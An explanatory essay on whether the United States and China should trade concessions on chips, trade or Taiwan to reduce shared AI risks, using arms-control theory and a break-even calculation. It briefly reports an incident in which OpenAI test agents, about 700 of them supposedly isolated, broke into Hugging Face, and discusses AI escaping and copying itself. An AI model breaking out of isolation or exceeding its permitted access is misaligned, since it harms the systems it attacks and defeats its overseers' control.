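# Grand bargains between rival great powers over shared technological danger, and the place of AI among national security priorities

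## Grand bargains, limited deals and the dangers two rivals can share

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence and are rivals over trade, technology, military influence in Asia and the future of Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Many AI researchers believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that would affect both countries, whichever one set it off. Should Washington and Beijing exchange concessions on chips, trade or Taiwan to make that catastrophe less likely, or should they negotiate over AI alone?

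It is easy to name the concessions each country could make, but much harder to say how much it would lose by making them. Washington could ease its chip controls, which since 2022 have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. It could also cut tariffs or end its commitment to help defend Taiwan. Beijing could accept limits on its AI developers or settle its maritime disputes with its neighbors. Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, for example, backed the chip controls in 2023 because they might keep the most advanced AI out of China's hands and give the United States a big lead. By 2026 he was arguing that they had failed, as he explained to The Wire China. Washington would give up a great deal by lifting the controls if his earlier view is right, but little if his later one is.

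### Kinds of agreement

A grand bargain is a single package in which rivals settle several major disputes together, each giving way on some to gain on others. The political scientist Charles Glaser set out a detailed example in *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015). The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan, while China would peacefully resolve its disputes in the South China and East China Seas and officially accept America's long-term military role in East Asia. Glaser argued that compromising in the maritime disputes would also show that China's aims were limited, which would ease the American fear that conceding Taiwan would only invite further demands.

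Détente is a lasting, deliberate reduction of tension between rivals, as between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. The two sides remain rivals and need not settle their main disputes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for "a new détente based on AI arms control."

A limited agreement covers one danger or one technology and leaves the wider rivalry as it is. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts one that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in Lima in November 2024. Without having to concede anything on chips or Taiwan, they agreed that a human being, not an AI system, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

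Arms control means agreement between powers to regulate some part of their military capability, such as the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. In a 1961 passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based it on the idea that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of competing in arms, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Donald Brennan, writing at about the same time, added that the controls should remove more danger than they introduce. An AI agreement could fail this test if the inspections it required gave away the inspected laboratories' secrets.

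Issue linkage means making agreement on one dispute depend on concessions in another. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger tried it with Moscow, tying nuclear and economic concessions to Soviet restraint in the Third World. Linkage can use threats as well as offers. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to obtain a mutual agreement on the pace of AI development, which he calls "throttling." Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed at their September 2026 summit to open the channel and to keep working on tariff cuts. These would be linked only if one were a condition of the other, such as no channel without the cuts.

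### Why rivals struggle to cooperate even when both would gain

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less secure and provoke a response. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, gives an example from a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum recommended building, but left out the possibility that neither side would build. Jervis thought this omission had strongly biased the analysis.

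Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Jervis found that cooperation becomes more likely when mutual cooperation brings large benefits, when mutual non-cooperation does great harm, when neither side can gain much by cheating or lose much by being cheated, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. AI strengthens some of these conditions and weakens others. The prospect of a catastrophe that hits everyone makes mutual non-cooperation far worse, which strengthens the case for a deal. But if the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate the other, cheating would bring an enormous gain and being cheated would be ruinous. A government that expects AI to become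 this powerful can therefore both want an agreement and distrust it.

Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its rival. A state may refuse a deal that would benefit both countries because it fears the other will gain more and turn the difference into power. Jervis notes in a footnote that his hopeful conclusions assume the benefits to the other side will not make it a greater threat later. If both countries slow AI development by the same amount, whichever is behind stays behind, and Salib assumes that China will reject a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

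Rivals also face the commitment problem, the difficulty of making a deal hold when one side will later have the power or the motive to break it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle of why rational states fight at all, since war is costly and they should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side (half of 100, less the 10), so both would be better off with any split that gives each more than 40.

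Now suppose that one of them will soon have an AI system that raises its chance of victory to 95 percent. From then on it can expect 85 from fighting and will accept nothing less, so its rival can get at most 15, compared with the 40 it could expect from fighting today. A promise to keep an even split would solve the problem, but no authority stands above the two states to enforce it, and the rising state will have reason to break it once it is stronger. Unless the rising state can hand over enough now to make up for its rival's later losses, the rival has a reason to attack first. Fearon concluded that preventive war between rational states comes from this inability to commit, and that a shift in power alone is not enough to cause it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the argument to the period before one state reaches superintelligence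 and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

The same problem can arise within an agreement about AI. A state might sign a pause, keep working in secret and attempt a breakout, which means leaving or cheating on the agreement fast enough to gain a decisive advantage before the other side can respond.

### Three dangers, and how far one state can protect itself

A shared catastrophic risk is a chance of disaster that would strike both rivals, whichever of them caused it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) count being overtaken by a rival among the dangers of racing. That danger is not shared, because the rival would consider the same event a victory. The two countries can share three other dangers: loss of control, misuse and a war caused by the race itself.

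Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Nobody has seen this happen on a catastrophic scale, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's inquiry as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At that meeting the two leaders agreed on a channel for AI incidents, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue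 and incident channel*.

A careful government can reduce the risk from its own laboratories but can do little about the risk from anyone else's. If several countries are each deciding whether a powerful system is safe enough to run, the least cautious one decides for all of them, a pattern Rendall and colleagues discuss as the "unilateralist's curse." A system that escaped in one country could also copy itself across the internet to others. Self-protection is therefore weakest against this kind of danger, but it still helps, because with only two or three developers at the frontier, one of them becoming careful removes a good part of the total risk.

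Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The culprits might be criminals or terrorists whom both governments would like to stop. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of large-scale AI-driven attacks on American banks. The Trump administration later kept two new models off the market while it assessed the harm their misuse could cause.

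A state has more ways to defend itself against misuse than against loss of control. Its banks can repair their software, its laboratories can guard dangerous pathogens, and its regulators can hold back a model. But these measures don't govern a model built abroad. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects Chinese models to match the American ones soon, and notes that people can misuse a model anywhere, whether its makers work in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Holding models back also delays the cautious country, which may let its rival catch up.

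War between the two countries is a different sort of danger because fear of AI could cause it, even if no system malfunctioned or fell into criminal hands. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Faster military systems leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A state that saw its rival nearing a decisive advantage might strike first. It might also push a crisis over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, to the edge of nuclear war. They also give reasons for doubt: politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another to stop research that looks harmless.

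To reduce this danger on its own, a state can keep humans in charge of its weapons and protect its nuclear forces from a first strike. Trump and Xi both endorsed human control in Shenzhen in November 2026, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither had explained how it would work. But states usually respond to insecurity by building more and building faster, which frightens the other side. A lead might give a state time to prevent loss of control, but it could also make war more likely.

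### How high to rank the danger, and how wide to make the deal

Much of the debate conflates two questions. The first is how high a state should rank reducing the danger from AI among its security aims when this conflicts with defending allies or winning the technological competition. The second is how many disputes a deal with the rival should cover, which does not follow from the answer to the first.

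Singer regards the most extreme risks from AI as real and wants Washington and Beijing to treat managing them as a shared interest. He nevertheless rejects "chips for safety," a trade of looser chip controls for Chinese safety commitments, and he calls a grand bargain leading to broad detente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable." These positions are consistent, because someone terrified of AI might want a safety agreement kept separate from tariffs and Taiwan so that a quarrel over either could not end it. Glaser, by contrast, proposed a bargain in 2015 that was as broad as any on offer but did not involve AI. He wanted to prevent a war over territory, and according to the MIT Security Studies Program (2025) he renewed the call to end the commitment to Taiwan in his book *Retrench, Defend, Compete*.

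Fear of AI can even lead the same person to consider both a treaty and confrontation. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, said in the summer of 2026 that the United States would probably have to consider a treaty with China, because China would exploit the delay if the United States tested its models slowly. His alternative was to disrupt China's AI industry by measures just short of war. The choice between them depends mainly on whether anyone could verify such a treaty, not on how dangerous AI is. Harris thinks verification would be "very hard."

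Views on how broad a deal should be fall into three groups. Supporters of a broad settlement think an agreement about AI alone will not last or reach far enough while the rest of the relationship stays hostile. Robert Wright, who reported Harris's remarks in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, argues that "surgical collaboration won't be enough". He wants close policy coordination backed by deep economic, cultural and scientific ties, which is closer to detente than to a bargain with listed concessions.

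Supporters of limited agreements answer that rivals can manage a common danger while competing over everything else. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two countries to negotiate.

Some want the United States to get well ahead before it offers terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would leave time for safety work, and that Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Trump has embraced the race but not the plan to offer terms afterward. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," he told reporters in July 2026.

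## Should the danger from AI outrank other national security aims?

A government could rank preventing an AI catastrophe above its other security aims out of self-interest alone. The argument has four premises. First, a state's primary duty is to keep its own people alive. Second, advanced AI could kill a large share of them, or take away their control over their future, within the period for which governments already plan. Third, the rival's cooperation would make this less likely. Fourth, the state could secure that cooperation by relaxing some other aim, such as holding back the rival's technology, and the expected loss from doing so would be smaller than the expected benefit. Someone who accepts these premises should want Washington to offer Beijing something, even if they care nothing for Chinese lives or for anyone born after 2100.

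Governments already say that survival comes first. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) begins its list of American aims with the "continued survival and safety of the United States as an independent, sovereign republic." This aim includes independence, so the United States would fail to achieve it under Chinese domination even if every American survived. Both analysts who fear Chinese supremacy in AI and those who fear that nobody will control AI can therefore appeal to it.

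The premise about probability is less certain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty percent of AI researchers in the survey thought that power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. Expected arrival dates have moved earlier quickly since then, and many people now expect human-level systems within a decade, well within the life of a submarine program. But Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on how dangerous such systems would be in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

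Cooperation would help because the least careful developer can endanger everyone, but states can get some of the benefits without a bargain. No government wants its rival to lose control of a powerful system, so each has a reason to freely share what it learns about alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The case for a bargain should therefore count only the safety it would add beyond this kind of voluntary sharing.

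### A break-even test

The premise about cost needs some arithmetic. Let L be the loss from an AI catastrophe and Δp the amount by which a deal lowers its probability. Let C be the certain cost of the concession. Let W be some other loss that the concession makes more likely, such as defeat in a regional war, and Δr the rise in its probability. The concession pays when

Δp × L > C + Δr × W

Suppose the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and the defeat as a loss of 10. The concession brings a certain loss of 0.2, in trade or prestige, and makes the defeat 5 percentage points more likely. Its total expected loss is 0.2 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.7. The concession is therefore worth making if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4 percent.

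That assumes the rival keeps its word. If the deal has only a one-in-three chance of holding, and the state bears the same losses either way, the state can expect only a third of the promised benefit. The promised fall in risk must then exceed 2.1 points for the deal to be worthwhile.

These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured any of them. Their use is to show which disagreements matter most.

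| Assumption | Fall in catastrophe risk needed if the deal is sure to hold | Fall needed if it has a one-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |
| The concession adds no risk of defeat | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| It adds 20 points of risk instead of 5 | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| The defeat counts as 50 because the war turns nuclear | 2.7 points | 8.1 points |
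| The catastrophe counts as 25 because the country recovers | 2.8 points | 8.4 points |

The certain harm from a concession is small here compared with the added risk of the other loss, so two people who agree about AI can still disagree about a concession because they disagree about deterrence in Asia. They can even disagree about whether a concession would raise that risk. Glaser thought that ending the commitment to Taiwan would make war with China less likely. If a concession lowered the risk of the other loss by 2 points, that would cancel the certain harm of 0.2, and any fall in AI risk would justify the concession.

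A deal also cannot remove more danger than there is, so its value depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. For someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, the starting deal is worth making if it removes at least 7 percent of the danger, or 21 percent if it has only a one-in-three chance of holding. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent needs the deal to remove at least 70 percent of the danger, and should refuse the unreliable version because even removing all of the danger would not be enough. Below 0.7 percent, even a perfect agreement is not worth making on these terms.

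A philosopher who counted every future life might set L so high that almost any reduction in risk would justify almost any concession, but a government that counts only its own living citizens cannot set it that high. The self-interested argument is easier for officials to accept, but it can fail to justify a concession.

If Washington could withdraw its concessions as soon as Beijing cheated, it would make the sacrifice only while it received the benefit, and the required fall would shrink back toward 0.7 points. A government can restore a tariff in a day, but it can't recall chips it has already shipped, and an ally it has abandoned may not come back.

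Some concessions might not be worth making, whatever the other side offered in return. Looser chip controls could increase the danger they were meant to reduce by bringing more laboratories to the frontier, each with its own chance of an accident. They could also help China gain a decisive lead. If they raised the chance of that by 2 percentage points, and Americans counted domination by China as a loss of 50, the required fall in catastrophe risk would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 points. Much of the argument over AI policy is about this last calculation.

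### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that AI calls for exceptional bargains. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. They argue that inventing a method, building reliable products from it, and getting organizations to change how they work are separate steps, and that the last is the slowest. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electric power because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to spread over decades too, which would give societies time to adapt.

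They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. They expect people to keep control of AI by the means already used for complicated systems, such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do without permission. They consider estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe too poorly grounded to guide policy. They would rather governments build resilience by strengthening the hospitals, networks and institutions that would have to absorb an attack or accident of any kind. Resilience is useful even if the catastrophe never comes, which may not be true of a concession to China.

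If they are right, Δp is too small to justify giving up much, and no official could say how small. But while slow adoption protects against sudden economic upheaval and rapid military change, it does much less against a system that escapes from the laboratory that built it, since that can happen before anyone has bought the product. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. Slow adoption also offers less protection against criminals, who can use AI without going through a procurement process.

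AI developers, whose use of AI matters most, have also adopted it fast. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, which may be the start of a cycle in which AI systems build better ones. They also cite sceptics who argue that even a brilliant design must still be procured and produced. How much protection those steps give depends on whether a dangerous system would need factories or only existing computers.

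### Fearon and the nuclear revolution

Another objection is that even if AI becomes extremely capable, it would not overturn the balance of power. James Fearon, whose 1995 article traced preventive war to the commitment problem, made this case in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people can. Fearon uses the term more loosely to cover everything from current systems to superintelligence.

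Fearon uses "the nuclear revolution" to mean that a state can now destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and that the enemy can't reliably prevent this. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison. Before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power, but North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon writes that war between great powers used to resemble a wrestling match and now resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more about the prize can win even if it is weaker.

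To undo this, AGI would have to give its owner either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Meanwhile, the target would be adding decoys and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and China could put them in Lake Qinghai.

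Fearon thinks defense is even harder because warheads need not arrive by missile. If traffickers can smuggle huge volumes of drugs into a country, a desperate government might smuggle in small nuclear devices.

Fearon calls the usual way of arguing about these matters "AGI Calvinball," after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. For every defense one person proposes, another can imagine an AI clever enough to defeat it. Fearon thinks this proves too much, because if AGI could do anything that physics allows, the rational policy would be to destroy all work on it immediately, everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

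Fearon's essay is a strong argument against panic about coming second, but a weaker one against a deal. If a secure nuclear arsenal would protect the United States even from a China with better AI, then Washington gives up less by letting China catch up, and the extra point that Chinese domination added to the break-even test mostly disappears. Fearon leaves one important exception, which is that AI could improve the targeting of ordinary missiles enough to help China disable American forces in the first phase of an attack on Taiwan, so a concession on chips could still hurt the United States there.

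Nuclear deterrence also works only on someone who has something to lose, and an AI system outside human control has no cities to threaten. Fearon writes that he has no considered view on artificial agents as a threat in their own right, so his essay gives little reason to revise estimates of the danger from loss of control. He does worry about misuse, because he expects AGI to give individuals and small groups the ability to make biological and chemical weapons. He thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing this, although the technology's civilian uses would make prevention extremely difficult.

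Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if it is by hypothesis beyond our ability to conceive. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

Some military writers also consider a technological surprise more plausible than Fearon does. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, allows that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command systems. Fearon may well be right that this is unlikely, but Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected its rival to neutralize its missiles might attack anyway.

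### Taiwan, allies and chips

China and the United States could fight a war over Taiwan with the forces they already have, and it could become nuclear. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) listed the most likely form of a Taiwan crisis among the most pressing threats to the United States and criticized the intelligence agencies for hedging on it. Someone who thinks this way would consider it a mistake to weaken deterrence now to reduce a speculative danger later.

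The break-even test shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose that abandoning Taiwan made a major war 20 points more likely, because Beijing took it as a sign of weakness, and that such a war counted as a loss of 50. The deal would have to lower the risk of AI catastrophe by more than 10 points, or by almost 31 if it had a one-in-three chance of holding. Most people who worry about AI would not claim that any agreement could lower the risk that much.

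The calculation counts against conceding Taiwan, but it doesn't settle whether AI is the greater danger or whether a smaller concession would be worth making. The two dangers also worsen each other. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could push a Taiwan crisis toward war, so an agreement that slowed the race might reduce both risks.

A subtler objection is that AI makes the old aims more important. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect the most significant changes to come through the established functions of statecraft, including deterrence and the resources behind national power. On this view, a government that takes AI seriously should guard its existing advantages more closely. Taiwan's chip factories become more valuable, as do the Dutch and Japanese firms that equip them. The chip controls become a main source of American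 power, so the United States should be least willing to trade them away.

This seems right but incomplete. Anyone who thinks AI will decide the balance of power should raise the figure for W. But if AI is powerful enough to make Taiwan's chip factories so valuable, it is probably also powerful enough to do great harm, so the other side of the inequality should rise too. Which side rises more depends on whether people will be able to control the systems built with those chips. Someone who expects they will should protect the chips, the allies and the lead, but someone who doubts it has less reason to want the lead, because the leading country may simply be the first to have an accident.

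### How governments rank AI in practice

The US government ranks AI very high, mostly as a contest to win. The 2025 strategy names five core interests abroad, and the last is that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing," should drive the world forward. It also lists AI among the technologies that will decide the future of military power. But the White House gives the top place to border security, which it calls "the primary element of national security." The strategy's statement of aims and priorities treats AI only as an advantage to keep and does not present it as a danger.

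The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 did give some attention to the danger from AI. It opened by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance," as quoted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a Washington think tank's annotated edition. Of the seven headings in the plan's international section, five concern exports to allies, Chinese influence in international bodies, and controls on chips and other technology. The last two concern testing the most advanced models for national security risks and investing in biosecurity. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer, welcomed that testing in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) and noted the plan's warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future."

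By March 2026 American intelligence agencies were calling AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the "most capable competitor" in it, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The order of topics in the agencies' report is weak evidence of what they fear most. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in her opening statement (2026) that the report followed an existing structure of priorities.

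The US government came closer to the argument for a bargain in August 2026. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) says that AGI "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats" and calls for the United States to lead in response. It says that guarding against such threats "cannot mean halting technological progress," and that being ahead makes a breakthrough less likely to catch the country by surprise. But it also accepts that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve American interests in some areas, and promises regular assessments of where to compete and where to hold back.

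Their examples of restraint were the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. They named AI as one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, along with undersea and space forces, and did not include it among these examples. But they defended restraint as a way to deny rivals an advantage and save resources, without appealing to humanity, so their reasoning would still fit some AI agreements.

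The US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently put winning the AI race first.

A more balanced list came from outside government in February 2025, when Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND identified five hard national security problems that AGI could pose. It might produce decisive "wonder weapons," shift the global balance of power, help nonexperts build weapons of mass destruction, create artificial agents that threaten global security, or increase instability between states. The first two mainly concern who gets ahead. The other three correspond closely to misuse, loss of control and war, the dangers that rivals can share. Fearon used the list to argue that fear of wonder weapons and lost power does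 not justify intensive racing, and that weapons in the hands of nonexperts deserve more attention. American strategy in 2025 and 2026 has instead put more emphasis on getting ahead.

China's government also puts survival first, but defines it differently. Its May 2025 white paper on national security describes the people's security as the purpose of its policy and political security as the foundation. Political security means above all the continued rule of the Communist Party. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage on public safety that also covered food, medicines and biosecurity. This placement treats AI as a hazard for the state to regulate and ranks it well below the party's survival. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

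### Why states seldom act on threats to everyone

Neither government, then, puts AI catastrophe first. One explanation is that both have looked at the evidence and found the danger small. Another comes from political scientists who study *securitization*, which means treating an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. A leader declares that something endangers the nation's survival, and if the public and other officials accept this, the government can do things that ordinary politics would not allow. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, for example, the United States created the Department of Homeland Security and gave its agencies broad surveillance powers.

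*Macrosecuritization* means doing the same on behalf of a much larger group, up to all of humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why it so often fails. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, covers the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the convention banning biological weapons and the debate over AI since 2014. No world authority can declare an emergency for humanity and act on it, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders hear one account in which humanity faces a common threat, and a competing one in which the new technology gives their nation more reason to fear a rival.

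Sears found that three conditions influence which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength and goals of the domestic groups promoting each account, and leaders' personal beliefs. When the national account prevails, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat." This fits Washington's documents well, since they describe AI as immensely important but almost entirely in terms of rivalry with China. But the theory doesn't prove that leaders are making a mistake, because the national account should prevail if the rival really is the greater danger.

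In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall, who also led the paper on the triple risk of racing, builds on Sears's work to ask why the world adopted nuclear weapons and then kept them. When they were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity's existence. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around the weapons and could not easily give them up. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how harmful it is. The political scientist Florian Rabitz describes a similar trap in international regulation. Uncertainty makes cooperation on a new technology very difficult at first, and by the time the uncertainty fades, society depends on the technology.

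Rendall's other explanation fits the self-interested argument less well. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that nuclear deterrence is bound to fail eventually but may be unlikely to fail soon. People alive today get most of the benefit, which is fewer major wars, and leave much of the expected harm to their descendants. For them, relying on nuclear weapons may be a good gamble. Each later generation can make the same calculation until a nuclear war happens.

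Surveys suggest that ordinary citizens don't rank national problems by danger alone. Many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues found in 1986 that people saw it as a worry for the distant future and something they could do nothing about. Politicians who have only a few years in office have the same reasons to put off dealing with it.

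A president who refuses a deal to reduce the danger from AI and a citizen who wants it may agree about every fact, because the president is considering a shorter period. Suppose AI carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year, and a deal would halve it. Over a four-year presidential term, the deal lowers the risk by just under 2 points, which justifies the reliable version of the starting concession but not quite the version with a one-in-three chance of holding. Over twenty years, the deal lowers the risk by almost 9 points, and if the concession's downsides stay the same, both versions are easily justified.

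The argument can therefore work without appealing to distant generations only if enough of the danger falls on people now alive and leaders now in office. Many AI researchers think it does. They regard superintelligence as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *transition risk*, a danger that people pass through only once, and the passage could come soon. Nuclear war is a *state risk*, which lasts as long as the weapons do. Rendall suspects that AI may be more like nuclear weapons than it seems, because aligning it could be a long and messy process and a solution might not last. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who picture AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, but the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows where it is. Rendall writes that one more rung might always be tempting under these conditions.

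Persuading governments to treat AI as a security matter may not help if they think only of national security. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 forum essay that applies Sears's theory, accuses Leopold Aschenbrenner of helping to cause the dangerous race he describes by presenting superintelligence as a contest the free world must win. On this view, a government could make AI its top security priority and make everyone less safe. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, reaches a related conclusion about nuclear war, that states which neglect humanity's survival also undermine their own. He proposes restoring relations among the great powers and moving toward "common security," in which rivals seek safety together.

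## The case for a broad settlement between the United States and China

Supporters of a broad settlement argue that managing AI would require extensive cooperation. Companies release new models every few months, so to be sure its rival was building nothing dangerous, a government would have to keep inspecting laboratories that the rival would rather keep closed. Hostile governments are unlikely to allow that for long. If this is right, Washington and Beijing cannot manage AI unless their broader relationship improves first, or at least at the same time.

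The journalist Robert Wright has argued along these lines for years. In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), he warned that a cold war between the two AI superpowers was "a recipe for apocalypse." His book *The God Test* (2026) develops the argument.

### Organic transparency

Discussing the book on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, Wright said the main reason to improve relations with China was that many of AI's dangers cross borders (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). To feel safe, people in each country would need to know that nobody in the other was building certain kinds of AI, which Wright thinks will be harder to establish than it was with nuclear weapons. He concedes that rivals on bad terms can still strike some deals, but he expects a handful of separate agreements to be too little as AI advances. He would add "organic transparency,"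 the knowledge that one country gains about another by being fully engaged with it and on good terms. In NonZero he describes this as an informal supplement to formal monitoring.

The nuclear comparison supports him. The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2024) writes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that a nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, which give off detectable radiation, and that the world's whole supply would roughly fill a school gymnasium. The main treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are larger and easier to count. By contrast, anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them. As Singer observes, models also change after release because developers update them and users discover new abilities, so an inspection can quickly go out of date.

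But coordination can be continuous without being intrusive. Two governments could compare methods of testing models every month without entering each other's laboratories. Ruling out a secret project to build superintelligence would take far more access. Wright's argument therefore applies much better to ambitious agreements, such as a long pause, than to modest ones.

There is some evidence that hostility between rivals hinders cooperation on shared dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that nuclear states refuse even balanced restraint partly because adversaries are reluctant to compromise with each other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the American campaign to slow Chinese AI for upending progress toward a global safety framework. At the first official talks on AI between the two countries, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to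 discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese, according to Singer, brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Washington had hoped to discuss only AI, but Beijing considered chips part of the subject.

Better relations could also make each government less afraid of the other's lead in AI, which no inspection can do. That fear depends on what a government expects its rival to do with the lead. Britain, for example, does not arm itself against American nuclear weapons. If Washington and Beijing feared each other less, each would have less to lose by coming second and could develop AI more slowly.

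Wright thinks Americans exaggerate the threat from China. Many people who worry about AI safety, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want the United States to reach superintelligence first because they believe China would impose its system of government on everyone else. Wright calls this an unexamined assumption and points out that China has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while American presidents have done so regularly. China's record is weak evidence of what it would do with a power nobody could resist, but the American record helps explain why Beijing might distrust assurances of restraint from Washington.

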